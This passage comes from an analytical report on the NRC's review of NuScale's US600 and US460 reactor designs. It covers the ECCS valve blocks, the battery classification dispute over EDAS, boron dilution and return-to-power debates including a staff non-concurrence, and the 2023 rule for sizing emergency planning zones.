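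On 2 July 2019 the commissioners sided with NuScale and told the staff to review the accident analysis without assuming that a block fails to close. They also told the staff, in a broader instruction that NuScale later quoted, to use risk-informed principles where strict application of a prescriptive rule is unnecessary for adequate protection. NuScale complained that it saw no use of this instruction in the rest of the US600 review. In May 2020 it told the agency that the instruction could have settled a separate question about slow leaks, for which NuScale had instead done more analysis.

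The staff had the stronger case on the evidence, because it is hard to justify an exception based on experience for a new valve that must seal at the first attempt. But even the staff did not predict a serious release, which favors NuScale's argument about consequences. The ruling decided only what the analysis had to assume, so whether the valves would work remained an open question.

### Testing the valves

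The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised that question in its final letter on the US600 in July 2020. It praised the passive cooling system but noted that valve performance was one of the most important contributors to the plant's calculated risk. It expected NuScale's planned qualification tests to show that the valves would still perform after long periods in operating conditions.

The committee was describing a large share of a very small total. In its 2020 analysis of slow leaks, for example, NuScale estimated a chance of about seven in a trillion per year that only some of the valves would open and core damage would follow. An estimate that low depends on failure rates for parts that no reactor had used, and on the assumption that the valves would not share a hidden defect. The NRC did not hold up the design over this. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR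 design review* (2020) reported that the staff agreed to issue the final safety evaluation after the committee's review.

NuScale had finished the tests by the time of the US460 review. It summarized them for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and the staff described their oversight and conclusions. In May 2025 the committee declared its remaining concerns about the valves resolved, specifying that these were about the valves "opening on demand". The tests are good evidence that the cooling will start when needed, but they can't show that the valves will stay shut at other times, because in the US460 that depends partly on a battery system.

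### How the US460 came to depend more on its batteries

NuScale removed the block from both of the US460's vent valves but kept it on the recirculation valves. If the trip valves lose power, the vent valves now open immediately, even at full pressure, and the recirculation valves open once the pressure has dropped. NuScale also fitted the ECCS valves with venturis, narrow throats that limit the discharge if a valve fails or opens by mistake. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the changes to the ECCS and to another set of pipes slightly raised the calculated frequency of core damage but greatly reduced that of a large release.

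Removing the block eliminated a part that might fail to close and ended the argument over its failure. It also meant that only electrical power kept two vent valves closed while the reactor was at full pressure. That power comes from EDAS, the augmented direct current power system. Each module has its own EDAS supply with four channels, and another part of the system serves the control room and other shared needs. If any two of a module's four channels lose power, the protection system responds as it would to a genuine alarm, shutting down the reactor, isolating the containment and opening the ECCS valves.

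If the plant loses alternating current, the EDAS batteries keep the valves shut for 24 hours, unless reactor conditions require them to open. NuScale calls this the hold mode. If nobody has restored alternating current by then, the system cuts power to the valves to save the remaining charge for the instruments that operators use after an accident, and the valves open. By that time the control rods have been in the core for a day and the decay heat has fallen a long way, so opening the valves is much less violent. Two of the four channels have 24-hour batteries and the other two have 72-hour batteries.

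Before NuScale formally applied for approval of the US460, the NRC staff assessed a draft of the application and reported several challenging or significant issues, including the classification of EDAS (NRC, 2022). The staff's later questions show why this concerned them. The US600 also had a 24-hour hold, but its vent valves had mechanical blocks as well. The batteries had a more important job in the US460, yet NuScale still classified them as neither safety-related nor significant to risk.

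### How likely the batteries are to fail at the wrong moment

NuScale's defence depended on the timing of a failure. The company set out its reasoning in a draft revision of the safety analysis, which it attached to one of its replies to the staff, NuScale's *Response to SDAA Audit Question*. (SDAA stands for standard design approval application.)

| When EDAS fails | What follows | NuScale's treatment |
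| --- | --- | --- |
| As the fault begins | The reactor shuts down at once, passive cooling starts and the vent valves open | Analysed |
| After the fault begins, before the control rods are fully in | The vent valves open while the reactor may still be producing power | Excluded as too unlikely |
| After the control rods are fully in | The vent valves open with the chain reaction stopped | Judged less severe than the analysed cases |

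The middle case is the dangerous one. A fault might, for example, send unusually cold water through the core and push the power above its normal level. If the batteries then failed before the rods dropped, the vent valves would open when the fuel was least able to tolerate a sudden loss of pressure.

The NRC staff called this a "smart failure" and asked in April 2023 how NuScale had calculated its likelihood. In its answer, also titled *Response to SDAA Audit Question*, NuScale put the frequency at 1.5 in 100 million per year, or about once in 67 million years of operation. It calculated this by treating the original fault and the battery failure as independent events and estimating how often both would happen within the same short period. The staff's question refers to a period of one hour.

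The staff pointed out that some faults develop over more than an hour. NuScale replied, in part, that operators watch the reactor's power closely and have to act promptly if it exceeds the licensed limit. The estimate rises in proportion to the length of the period, so using ten hours instead of one would raise it to only 1.5 in 10 million per year. The assumption of independence matters more, because multiplying the two probabilities gives the wrong answer if the event that disturbs the reactor also disables the batteries. NuScale therefore needed physical evidence that one event would not do both, and it pointed to separate rooms, three-hour fire barriers, separately routed cables and protection against earthquakes.

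The failure rate of the batteries was also uncertain, because the nuclear industry's operating data do not cover the sealed cells that EDAS uses. NuScale started from a generic rate for other batteries, then raised it by as much as a factor of ten to test the effect. The calculated chance of the whole system failing rose about fivefold. In July 2023 the staff asked why a factor of ten was enough to cover the uncertainty. In the published part of its reply, NuScale argued instead that the result hardly mattered. The risk model uses the batteries only for the 24 hours after a loss of alternating current. Even at the higher rate, the batteries were less likely to fail than the plant was to go 24 hours without regaining outside power, and the ECCS valves would open in either case.

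NuScale also doubled the failure frequency of EDAS in the risk model, and the calculated frequencies of core damage and large releases did not change. This is weaker evidence than it appears because, as NuScale explained, the model counts the opening of the ECCS valves after a loss of EDAS as a success, since open valves cool the core. The model can therefore show that losing the batteries is unlikely to melt the core, but not whether the valves opened early enough to damage some of the fuel, which was the staff's concern.

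### Why the staff accepted the classification

In their combined feedback on NuScale's answers, the staff still saw "no evidence" that EDAS would be as reliable as a Class 1E system or that it was not significant to risk. They called the reliability in the risk assessment "aspirational" because NuScale had taken it from safety-grade supplies in operating plants. NuScale had therefore assumed much of the equivalence that the calculation was supposed to support. The staff added that nothing prevented an owner from running the plant indefinitely with one channel out of service, which would leave the system vulnerable to a single random failure.

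The staff wanted NuScale to add EDAS to its list of risk-significant equipment and to write technical specifications for it. Technical specifications are licence limits, and if a plant breaches one, its operators have to fix the problem within a set time or, in many cases, shut the reactor down. The staff argued that EDAS qualified because it protected the fuel by keeping the vent valves shut at least until the control rods had dropped.

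NuScale rejected the charge that it had no evidence. The NRC had approved its method for comparing the system with a Class 1E one in 2017, and the company had carried out the comparison. It also repeated its argument that an unwanted opening of the valves would not be a breach of the coolant boundary. On technical specifications, it argued that a plant could not run at power without EDAS, because losing the supply shuts the reactor down and opens the valves. This is correct for a complete loss, but it does not answer the staff's point about a plant that keeps running with one channel missing.

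NuScale and NRC electrical engineers met on 22 April 2024 to review the system in detail. Afterwards NuScale supplied a summary of qualification work on an equivalent sealed battery and added commitments to its safety analysis. The plant's owner would have to control the availability of EDAS through a requirements manual and include the system in the maintenance programme that NRC rules require. NuScale now states in the analysis that these controls will keep the system's reliability equivalent to that of a typical Class 1E supply, and that testing and maintenance will take no more than one channel out of service.

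In its 2025 evaluation, the NRC accepted EDAS as a system that is not safety-related but has augmented quality. Its batteries and distribution panels must meet a quality assurance programme scaled to their importance. The equipment sits in buildings designed for the strongest earthquakes, and its divisions have no cross-connections. NuScale also applied the single-failure criterion to the parts that prevent the ECCS valves from opening when they shouldn't. The staff found reasonable assurance that the system would work as designed. They required no technical specifications for it and did not classify it as risk-significant.

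The outcome resembles the option NuScale liked less in 2019, in which a dependable power supply that is not safety-grade keeps dangerous demands on the valves rare. This seems reasonable for a hazard of this size. If the batteries fail at the worst moment, the likely harm is damage to some fuel inside an intact containment, and the core melts only if something else fails too. But the protection now depends a good deal on a manual that the owner controls, whereas the staff had asked for limits written into the licence.

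### Whether the design really does without electricity

This history helps in judging a contradiction in the staff's reasons for the GDC 17 exemption. The staff say that EDAS performs an important-to-safety function, but also that the design doesn't rely on power for any such function.

One way to reconcile the two statements is to read "rely" as accident analysts use it. NuScale's analysis of design-basis events takes no formal credit for EDAS and shows acceptable results when EDAS fails at the start. In that sense the plant does not rely on it. But the analysis leaves out a slightly later failure, before the rods are in. NuScale justified the omission partly by the quality of EDAS, so the analysis still relies on EDAS not failing at that point.

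A better reading is that no safety-related function needs electricity, but one important-to-safety function does, and EDAS is good enough to perform it. This reading would support much the same exemption, but it would affect which design changes a later applicant has to justify. A company building a US460 could argue that cheaper batteries or weaker controls do not matter if the reason for the exemption is that the plant needs no power, but such a change plainly requires a new justification if the reason includes the quality of EDAS.

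The staff's handling of the single-failure criterion leaves the same uncertainty. In their list of augmented provisions, they recorded that NuScale applies the criterion to EDAS under an industry standard that the NRC endorses, and they referred readers to a later passage for their assessment. There they wrote only that the guidance endorsing the standard does not apply, because EDAS is not safety-related. Similarly, NuScale will inspect and test the system periodically, but its stated reasons are operational and commercial, along with protecting the owner's investment. The staff accepted the programme. The plant may well get the same tests as it would if the stated purpose were safety, but an owner who tests equipment to protect an investment can more easily decide to test it less.

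### Looking for both kinds of dependence

Engineers usually ask whether a passive system can act when electrical power fails. NuScale's valves show that they also need to ask whether the system relies on that power to keep it from acting when it should not. To check this, engineers can list every part that moves when it loses power, then consider whether that movement is safe at full power, during a fault, just after shutdown and a day later. Control rods pass easily because dropping them is safe in almost any state. The vent valves pass a day after shutdown but may fail the check during a power surge.

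When a valve movement is unsafe, the reviewer has to find the part that prevents it and ask for evidence about that part. In the US600 that part was a mechanical block, and in the US460 it is a set of batteries. A test that cuts all power at the start would miss the dependence on batteries, because a complete and immediate loss also shuts the reactor down. The reviewer therefore has to test partial and delayed power losses as well.

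Reactor designs depend on electricity in different ways. A dead battery can't open Holtec's valves early, but it also can't start the cooling. NuScale accepted the risk that a dead battery could open its valves early so that cooling could start without power. For either design, the exemption should state what electricity still does, so that a later builder knows which equipment the approval depends on.

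## Following an accident to a stable end: boron dilution and return to power

Suppose the ECCS valves open when they should, water covers the core throughout, and operators take no action for 72 hours. The plant has then met the standard that allowed NuScale to do without safety-grade power, but it has not returned to its original state. Passive cooling boils water in one place and condenses it in another, which leaves the dissolved boron behind. If the nearly boron-free water later reaches the core, the chain reaction could restart. NuScale, the NRC staff and ACRS spent much of 2020 arguing about how serious this risk was and who had to solve it.

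### How boiling separates water from boron

Operators of pressurized water reactors dissolve boron, a neutron absorber, in the coolant to limit the reactivity of fresh fuel, and lower the concentration as the fuel burns up. José March-Leuba, a member of ACRS, said at a July 2020 meeting that a US600 module's coolant would contain about 1,200 parts per million of boron at the start of a fuel cycle (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Open Session*, 2020).

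After the ECCS valves open, the boron moves as follows:

1. Decay heat boils water in the core. Nearly all the boron stays behind in the liquid.
2. The steam leaves through the vent valves and condenses on the containment wall as almost pure water.
3. This water flows through the recirculation valves into the downcomer and then into the lower plenum, the space beneath the core. It pushes the original borated water ahead of it into the core.
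4. Within hours, most of the boron is in the core and the riser, while the downcomer, the lower plenum and part of the containment hold water with very little.

So far this does no harm, because the core has more boron than before and dilute water enters only as fast as the core boils water away. The danger is that a disturbance could push a large amount of dilute water into the core before it can mix.

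Dilution can also begin before the ECCS valves open. While the decay heat removal system cools the reactor, the water level may drop below the top of the riser, so liquid no longer spills over into the downcomer. Steam still gets across, condenses on the cold steam generator tubes and the vessel wall, and runs down as nearly pure water.

A rough calculation gives the timescale. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from NuScale's analysis. Decay heat of 1.6 MW, which is 1% of a US600 module's full power, boils about 0.76 kg of water a second. Suppose pure condensate flows at that rate into a region holding 10,000 kg of water, mixes perfectly, and pushes an equal amount out towards the core. The boron concentration *C* then falls in proportion to itself:

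dC/dt = −(0.76 / 10,000) × C per second, which gives C(t) = C₀ × exp(−t / 3.6 hours)

Half the boron has left the region after two and a half hours, and only about 4% remains after 12 hours. If the water started at 1,200 parts per million, it contained 12 kg of boron, and more than 11 kg has moved into the core and riser by then. In a real module the rate would change as decay heat fell, and the water would not mix perfectly.

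Engineers compare the calculated boron concentration with the critical concentration, below which the chain reaction could restart if the diluted water filled the core. According to ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), the concentration in the downcomer falls below this level a few hours after the ECCS valves open. That is early in the 72-hour period for which the plant is supposed to need no help.

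### The exemption for a stuck control rod

NuScale also needed the NRC's permission for a different kind of restart, which does not depend on boron moving around the module. GDC 27 requires the control rods, together with any boron the emergency cooling system adds, to control the chain reaction well enough after an accident to keep the core coolable, with a margin for stuck rods. The US600's emergency cooling system adds no boron, and NuScale's analysis showed that if the strongest rod failed to drop, the reactor could shut down and then restart by itself.

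ACRS listed the conditions needed for a return to power. The strongest control rod would have to stay out of the core for at least 24 to 48 hours, and the fuel would have to be near the end of its cycle, when the coolant has little boron. The core would also have to be cold, because colder water is denser and slows neutrons better, which helps the chain reaction. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, would need 24 to 36 hours to decay.

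The NRC staff found the exemption acceptable, and the committee agreed because the event was unlikely and mild. The reactor would return to at most 2% of full power, about 3 MW, which would not threaten the fuel. Operators would have a day or more to free the rod, flood the containment with borated pool water, or add boron through the chemical and volume control system, which normally adjusts the amount and chemistry of the coolant.

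NuScale thought the stuck-rod assumption was unfair to its small core. In slides from 2020, it pointed out that losing one rod assembly means losing one of 16 in its design but only one of 53 in Westinghouse's AP1000. It also argued that the criteria were never meant to make designers assume a stuck rod over the long term. The comparison is fair, but a small core with few rods depends more on each one, so the assumption also exposes a weakness in the design.

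The exemption came with a replacement criterion that prohibits fuel failure in design-basis accidents. It also prohibits a return to power in a design-basis event if all the control rods are inserted. According to the NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses*, a chapter of the staff's final safety evaluation of the US600, the criterion rules out fuel failure because NuScale had not studied a return to power with damaged fuel. The staff considered this appropriate because other parts of the safety case, including the estimates of radioactive release, also assume that the fuel stays intact.

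| | Restart with a stuck rod | Restart through boron dilution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The core cools and xenon decays | Dilute water enters the core |
| Control rods | Strongest rod out | Possibly all in |
| Worst time in the fuel cycle | The end, with little boron left | The beginning, with the most boron to lose |
| Speed | A day or two | Possibly minutes once a disturbance begins |
| Covered by the exemption | Yes | No, if all rods are in |

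Some ACRS members thought NuScale should have strengthened the design's safety-grade features instead of relying on an exemption, but all agreed that a restart after shutdown is undesirable and that the exemption should not become a precedent for future designs.

### NuScale's claim that no credible mechanism existed

In an early report on long-term cooling, NuScale stated that nothing could push a large volume of dilute water into the core, so there was "no credible mechanism for recriticality due to boron dilution". The NRC staff challenged this in May 2018, pointing out that steam would condense in the containment and return to the reactor vessel as dilute water, and that a broken feedwater pipe could add more. They asked NuScale to calculate where the boron would go.

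NuScale's *Supplemental Response to NRC Request for Additional Information No. 484* (2019) gives the company's best argument against boron dilution. In a conventional plant, a plug of pure water can collect in the large pipes and then suddenly enter the core. NuScale's module lacks those pipes. Condensate returns only as fast as the core boils water away, and boiling leaves the boron behind, so boron accumulates in the core, where it is most useful. NuScale calculated the boron concentration in the core region for 72 hours under pessimistic assumptions and for seven days under more realistic ones, and found no overall dilution in either case.

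This was a sound account of what happens if everyone leaves the module alone. But NuScale treated boron injection only as help that the core did not need, and did not consider that injecting water might push the diluted downcomer water into the core. The company also used the seven-day result from this incomplete account to argue for a second piece of relief, that the chemical and volume control system did not need the extra oversight the NRC applies to some equipment that is not safety-related.

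ACRS turned its attention to the downcomer in early 2020. On 27 February, after the committee's meetings, NuScale filed an internal report on its failure to follow through properly on its ranking of the physical effects that the safety analysis should cover. In April, NuScale told the committee that a small coolant leak was probably the worst case and that it planned to change when the ECCS valves open. At a meeting that month, March-Leuba objected that the solution needed ten valves to work without fail, according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*.

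On 1 June the committee wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until NuScale resolved the problem. In the same letter, ACRS's *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), it also questioned the company's risk figures. NuScale had estimated the frequency of core damage at 3 in 10 billion per module per year, against an NRC benchmark of 1 in 10,000. The committee did not accept that NuScale had demonstrated such a large margin, partly because the risk assessment left out boron dilution. The committee expected operator errors to contribute much of the risk, especially errors of commission, in which someone takes a harmful action.

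### The first design changes

NuScale added holes to the US600's riser wall so that borated water can pass into the downcomer even when the water level has dropped below the top of the riser. It also set the ECCS valves to open earlier, before the water in the downcomer is diluted enough for the rush of water at opening to be dangerous.

Both changes worked for the cases they addressed. NuScale's analysis showed that boron in the downcomer stays above the critical concentration while the decay heat removal system cools the reactor and, during coolant leaks, until the ECCS valves open. The staff's own evaluation confirmed this out to 72 hours.

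Once the valves open, however, the water level falls below the holes and they stop working. The downcomer then dilutes as before. When NuScale presented the changes on 3 June, the committee asked what would happen when operators tried to refill the module. They could inject water into the riser, spray it into the pressurizer, or pump it into the containment. None of these systems is safety-related, and NuScale had not analysed their effect on the dilute water.

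### An NRC reviewer refuses to sign

Shanlai Lu, an NRC staff reviewer, formally declined to agree to several sections of the US600 safety evaluation. The agency allows its employees to do this and calls it a non-concurrence. Lu's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, dated 6 July 2020, presents the technical case.

Lu and several colleagues made preliminary calculations for each way of adding water, assuming injection began an hour after the ECCS valves opened. Their results are in dollars, a unit for changes in reactivity. In a reactor whose chain reaction is exactly in balance, adding less than one dollar raises the power relatively gradually, because the reaction still depends on neutrons that some fission products release seconds later. Above one dollar, the reaction can grow without those neutrons, and power can rise in a fraction of a second.

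- **Pressurizer spray:** the cold spray condenses steam at the top of the vessel, and the drop in pressure draws dilute water into the core. It replaces all the water there within 60 seconds and adds about 21 dollars. Lu expected the core to fail.
- **Pumping water into the containment:** at 100 gallons (about 380 litres) a minute, the rising water pushes dilute water into the core over about 15 minutes. The total is again about 21 dollars, which Lu considered more than enough to restart the reactor with every rod in.
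- **Injection into the riser:** cold water collapses the steam bubbles there and draws dilute water up from below. The calculations showed large oscillations, but Lu wanted more work before estimating the damage.

Lu also estimated how often this might melt the core. The inputs were an ECCS opening at least once in 1,000 years, a one-in-three chance that the coolant held enough boron for dilution to matter, and a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 that an operator would wrongly start an injection system. Multiplied together, these give between 0.33 and 3.3 in a million per year. Lu's stated range extends to 33 in a million, which would require the valves to open ten times as often. The lowest figure is about a thousand times NuScale's estimate for all accidents combined, though the whole range is below the NRC's benchmark for core damage. The estimate therefore cast more doubt on NuScale's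 claim to an exceptional margin than on its claim to meet the basic standard.

As a remedy, Lu proposed a passive system for adding boron. NuScale's engineers had learned a lot about how boron moves, and Lu thought they could design the system within the existing review schedule.

### The supervisor's reply

Lu's supervisor rejected the objections point by point in the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, arguing mainly that unsafe water injection falls outside the design-basis analysis. The chemical and volume control system shuts itself off before the water level falls to the riser holes, so it is already off when dilution begins. Operators have to take several deliberate steps to restart it or to use the system that floods the containment, and a future owner's procedures would not tell them to inject water when doing so was unsafe. Unsafe injection would be an error that takes several deliberate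 actions, and the NRC considers such errors in the risk assessment instead.

For the risk assessment, the NRC supervisor relied on a separate study by the agency's research office. That study found that riser injection could cause a violent power surge, but only if a small coolant leak occurred, the control rods failed to drop, and the ECCS valves failed to open. Operators would then have to lower the pressure by other means and inject water unusually fast despite a large difference in boron concentration. Even partly inserted rods would probably prevent the surge. The researchers also expected water to circulate within the riser and core, which would mix the boron.

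Lu had also warned that the reactor might restart even if nobody added water. NuScale assumed thorough mixing between the core and the riser. Lu calculated that with slightly less mixing, the reactor would restart after about 9 hours with one rod stuck and about 20 hours with all rods in. Lu also thought NuScale had underestimated how much boron escapes with the steam. The supervisor had better evidence here. Experiments showed that boron mixes well wherever water is boiling, and the higher measurements of escaping boron represented a theoretical maximum that a NuScale module would not approach at low temperatures. NuScale had also shown that the module could tolerate a much higher rate of boron loss.

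The reply is less convincing about recovery because it treats injection as a mistake that good procedures will prevent, when somebody eventually has to add borated water. March-Leuba explained at the July meeting that after a leak inside the containment, the owner has to move the module to the refuelling area for repair, and that the coolant must first contain roughly 1,700 parts per million of boron. The operators therefore need a procedure for injecting water safely as well as a warning about the dangers.

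The supervisor responded to Lu's proposed remedy by writing that the NRC does not propose or mandate a particular design change where an applicant has several ways to meet the rules, and that a passive boron system was unnecessary anyway. NuScale had added statements to its application that recovery must take boron dilution into account. The supervisor considered these statements and the wording of the staff's evaluation sufficient notice to a future licence applicant.

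### What ACRS could and could not agree on

Four days after Lu's report, the committee met to prepare its letter. March-Leuba and Walter Kirchner, who led the committee's NuScale review, disagreed sharply about how to describe the hazard, according to the NRC transcript.

March-Leuba first cited a figure from Lu's presentation that the downcomer and the upper part of the water in the containment together held about 14 times as much water as the core. Even if the first dilute water to arrive mixed with borated water, more would keep coming. Losing all 1,200 parts per million of boron would add about 20 dollars of reactivity, and heating the fuel to its full-power temperature would offset only about three. He agreed that pumping water into the containment would add reactivity slowly, at roughly a dollar a minute, but he had seen no calculation showing that the core could absorb the total.

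Kirchner objected that 20 dollars was a theoretical maximum that the core would never experience. NuScale's own calculation suggested that the chain reaction would restart when the dilute water had risen only about a foot and a half (half a metre) into the core. The core would then heat up and respond long before dilute water filled it, so the outcome depended on how fast the water arrived and how well it mixed. Another member, Dennis Bley, added that all the original boron was still in the vessel, mostly in the core and riser, so complete mixing would leave conditions no worse than at the start. March-Leuba answered that the incoming water would have to mix with the tall column in the riser as well as the water in the core, and nobody had shown that it would.

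They did agree that the case needed analysis and that core damage was possible. Kirchner also suggested that NuScale could calculate how long the downcomer takes to lose its safety margin, and that the plant's technical specifications could then require operators to act before that time. This is sensible, but it is in tension with the case for passive safety. NuScale's plant can go 72 hours without operator action, yet under this proposal operators should sometimes step in within hours, because waiting makes the later recovery more delicate.

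The committee sent its report on 29 July, along with a separate letter on boron. It found reasonable assurance that a US600 could operate without undue risk, and recommended that the NRC approve the design. Eight weeks earlier, it had refused to reach a conclusion until the dilution problem was resolved. The riser holes and new valve settings had since dealt with part of the problem, and the committee was willing to leave the rest to future licence applicants.

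ACRS wrote that recovery strategies needed a stronger technical basis than NuScale had documented, because operators have no instrument that shows how the boron is distributed in the module. It expected the staff to make sure, with a high degree of confidence, that these strategies would prevent core damage. The committee also disagreed with the staff's view that NuScale did not need to add dilution to its risk assessment, and asked for an update at the licence stage.

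The staff replied on 25 August. On 4 November ACRS (2020) wrote back that it disagreed with the staff's response to three of its conclusions and recommendations on boron, and would return to the subject when someone applied for a licence.

### Three recoveries that nobody had analysed

In the meantime, March-Leuba had written a memorandum on what he thought a future reviewer should examine. *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020), dated 19 October, concentrates on a late step in the recovery, when operators have refilled the module enough that water spills over the top of the riser into the downcomer again. This restarts natural circulation and makes the flow into the core much stronger, so any dilute water left in the downcomer could enter the core quickly.

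The memorandum describes three ways this could happen that, to March-Leuba's knowledge, nobody had fully analysed:

1. Operators pump water into the containment, and the chain reaction restarts. Steam bubbles make the water in the riser swell until it spills over. This restores some circulation, which draws in more dilute water faster.
2. Operators pump water into the containment, and good mixing keeps the reactor shut down. But the inflow has pushed some dilute water up the downcomer, above the recirculation valves, where condensate keeps adding to it. When the riser overflows, circulation sweeps this water into the core.
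3. Operators inject borated water only into the riser. Some flows backwards into the bottom of the downcomer, but dilute water remains higher up, around the steam generator tubes. It moves when circulation returns.

The second case is the most instructive because the operators appear to succeed. The reactor stays shut down and the water level rises as planned, but the last step of the recovery creates the hazard. March-Leuba doubted that water would mix well vertically in the narrow spaces around the steam generator tubes. He did not predict core damage in any of the three cases or claim that the list was complete.

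### Whether recovery could wait for a licence

The case for waiting was strong, and March-Leuba accepted part of it. NuScale had not finished designing the equipment outside the modules, including details that determine how operators would inject water. Without those details, nobody could calculate the scenarios accurately. A future owner would write the operating procedures and would need a licence before running a US600. The NRC staff had made no finding on NuScale's guidelines for those procedures, so the certification would not prevent a later reviewer from rejecting them. Passive cooling would also give operators time to think before they injected anything.

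But the certification settled most of the hardware. If the licence review found no safe way to refill the module, the solution might be a new component, and an owner would have to seek a departure from the certified design to add it. The NRC left three other matters open in the certification, including the steam generator tubes, but not boron recovery. March-Leuba argued at the July meeting that NuScale should first identify one clear path to a safe state, even if the owner later changed it. That seems right, because the choice of hardware depends on whether any workable procedure exists, although the detailed procedures can wait for the finished plant.

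The dispute also shows why the end point of a safety analysis matters. NuScale's analysis ran for 72 hours and checked that the core was covered and shut down. March-Leuba wanted it to continue until the pressurizer had its normal water level again and natural circulation had resumed. To get from the first point to the second, operators need pumps and valves that are not safety-related, and the pumps need electricity. A passive system can work as designed and still leave the plant with a new hazard. Reviewers of a claim that a plant needs no power or operators for a certain period should therefore ask what state the plant will be in when that period ends, and how people will bring it to a state they can safely maintain.

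### Boron baskets in the US460

NuScale changed the hardware in its next design, the US460, which has riser holes at several heights to promote mixing over a wider range of water levels. It also has the kind of system Lu had asked for, with baskets of boron inside each containment vessel. After the ECCS valves open, the boron dissolves into the water returning to the reactor, with no need for electricity or an operator. That water is then no longer nearly boron-free, so a sudden flow of it into the core is much less dangerous.

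NuScale tested how the boron dissolves, and the NRC staff reviewed the design. The staff asked about the amount of boron in the baskets, the size and position of the riser holes, and each part's resistance to water flow. NuScale first answered these questions in April 2023. The details matter because the baskets work only if enough water passes through them. Too much boron in the core is also a problem, because it could solidify out of the water and obstruct cooling. NuScale had already considered this limit for the US600.

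With the added boron, NuScale no longer predicts a return to power when the strongest rod sticks, so it did not request an exemption from GDC 27. At an ACRS subcommittee meeting in April 2025, NuScale's licensing manager, Thomas Griffith, said the company had listened to the feedback on the US600 and called the change a substantial improvement in safety, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, Nuscale Design-Centered Committee, Open Session* (2025). The change shows that a passive solution was practical and that a designer can sometimes remove the need for an exemption instead of defending it, though it does not prove that Lu's estimates of core damage were right. The US600 remains certified without the baskets, so anyone who built that version would face the questions raised in 2020.

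The evidence that the US460 would stay shut down is good, but the margin is limited. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that the smallest calculated margin to a restart during extended passive cooling was small, although NuScale had identified several pessimistic assumptions in its model. The staff checked NuScale's results with computational fluid dynamics, which simulates the flow in much finer detail, and concluded that the boron mixes well enough to keep the reactor shut down while the ECCS valves open and afterward. The committee accepted this conclusion and considered its concerns about a return to power resolved.

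The committee still recommended that NuScale quantify the pessimistic assumptions in its analysis. A small margin calculated with very pessimistic assumptions may be safer than a larger one calculated without them, but a reader can't tell until someone measures how much those assumptions contribute. The committee also wanted the core operating limits report, which sets a plant's limits for each load of fuel, to show enough margin for extended passive cooling at every refueling. Each new load changes the mix of fresh and used fuel, and therefore the amount of boron needed to keep the reactor shut down.

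## Sizing an emergency planning zone under the 2023 rule

The emergency planning zone (EPZ) is the area around a plant where the operator and local authorities plan evacuation and other prompt protective actions in advance, in case the plant's defences fail to protect the core. To size it, analysts estimate the source term, which is the amount, type and timing of the radioactive material that escapes. They then calculate how far downwind the plume must travel before the dose is low enough that nobody needs to evacuate promptly. For four decades, the owners of large American plants did not have to do this calculation because the government had done a single one that applied to all of them.

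### Where 10 miles and 50 miles came from

In 1978 a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published NUREG-0396, a report that advised state and local governments how far from a reactor to plan. The task force considered basing the distance on risk, cost-effectiveness or the range of possible accident consequences. It chose the range of consequences, according to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), the notice that contains the new zone rule. The plans were supposed to reduce people's exposure in accidents where doses could exceed the EPA's protective action guides. Each guide is a projected dose at which officials should recommend a particular action, such as evacuation.

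The task force took its accidents from the Reactor Safety Study, a federal estimate of reactor risk from 1975. In those accidents, a major release could begin anywhere from less than an hour to several hours after the trouble started. The task force assumed a core melt, with a stated frequency of 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and worked out the chance of exceeding various doses at each distance. It followed those chances down to 0.1%. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors* (2023), also called Regulatory Guide 1.242, lists three tests that the resulting zone passed:

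- Doses from design-basis accidents stay below the protective action guides outside the zone.
- Doses from most core melts do too.
- In the worst core melts, immediately life-threatening doses generally do not occur outside the zone.

The task force described the distance of "about 10 miles" as a judgment and expected the zone's actual shape to depend on the site. In the worst accidents, people beyond the zone might still need protection, and the task force expected officials to extend their response during the accident, using the same reasoning as inside the zone. For contaminated food and water, it chose a distance of about 50 miles.

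In 1980 the NRC wrote both distances into its regulations. It allowed case-by-case zones for gas-cooled reactors and for reactors producing less than 250 MW of heat, because these contain less radioactive material and would often release it more slowly. Three small plants received plume zones of 5 miles: Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor of 842 MW, and two boiling water reactors, Big Rock Point (240 MW) and La Crosse (165 MW). Under this rule a US600 module, at 160 MW, could also have had a case-by-case zone. A US460 module, at 250 MW, would have needed an exemption because it is not below the limit.

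Designers had long been asking for something more general. In 1993 the commissioners thought it too early to settle emergency planning for advanced reactors, but told the staff to stay open to simpler requirements for designs with larger safety margins. The SMR Regulators' Forum (2018), a group of national regulators, reported that developers of small reactors were adding design features to reduce the need for emergency planning, and were asking authorities in many countries to revise the distances.

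### Who may use the rule, and its two criteria

The American rule, which is voluntary, took effect on 18 December 2023. It covers small modular reactors, reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, and certain other new facilities, such as plants that make medical isotopes. The limit for a small modular reactor is 1,000 MW of heat per module. The NRC added "per module" after a commenter pointed out that the draft limit might apply to the whole plant. A six-module US460 plant therefore qualifies, although it produces 1,500 MW of heat in total. The NRC left out larger water-cooled reactors because they already had a workable system and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing it.

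The NRC preferred a general rule to more one-off exemptions like the one it granted for NuScale's electrical supply, because an exemption gives the public little opportunity to take part and its outcome is hard for applicants to predict. The agency received comments on the proposal from 2,212 people and organisations, although 2,087 of the submissions were form letters. The expected savings were small, with the NRC estimating a net benefit to itself and the industry of between $8 million and $15 million.

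Under 10 CFR 50.33(g)(2), the plume zone is the area that meets two criteria:

1. The projected dose to the public exceeds 1 rem (10 millisieverts) over the 96 hours from the release, considering the likelihood of the accident, its source term and timing, and the weather.
2. Predetermined, prompt protective measures are necessary there.

The dose in the first criterion is the total effective dose equivalent, which adds the dose from radiation outside the body to the dose from material a person breathes in. One rem is roughly what an average American receives in a year and a half from natural and medical sources. The 96-hour period matches EPA guidance that the early phase of an emergency response generally lasts up to four days.

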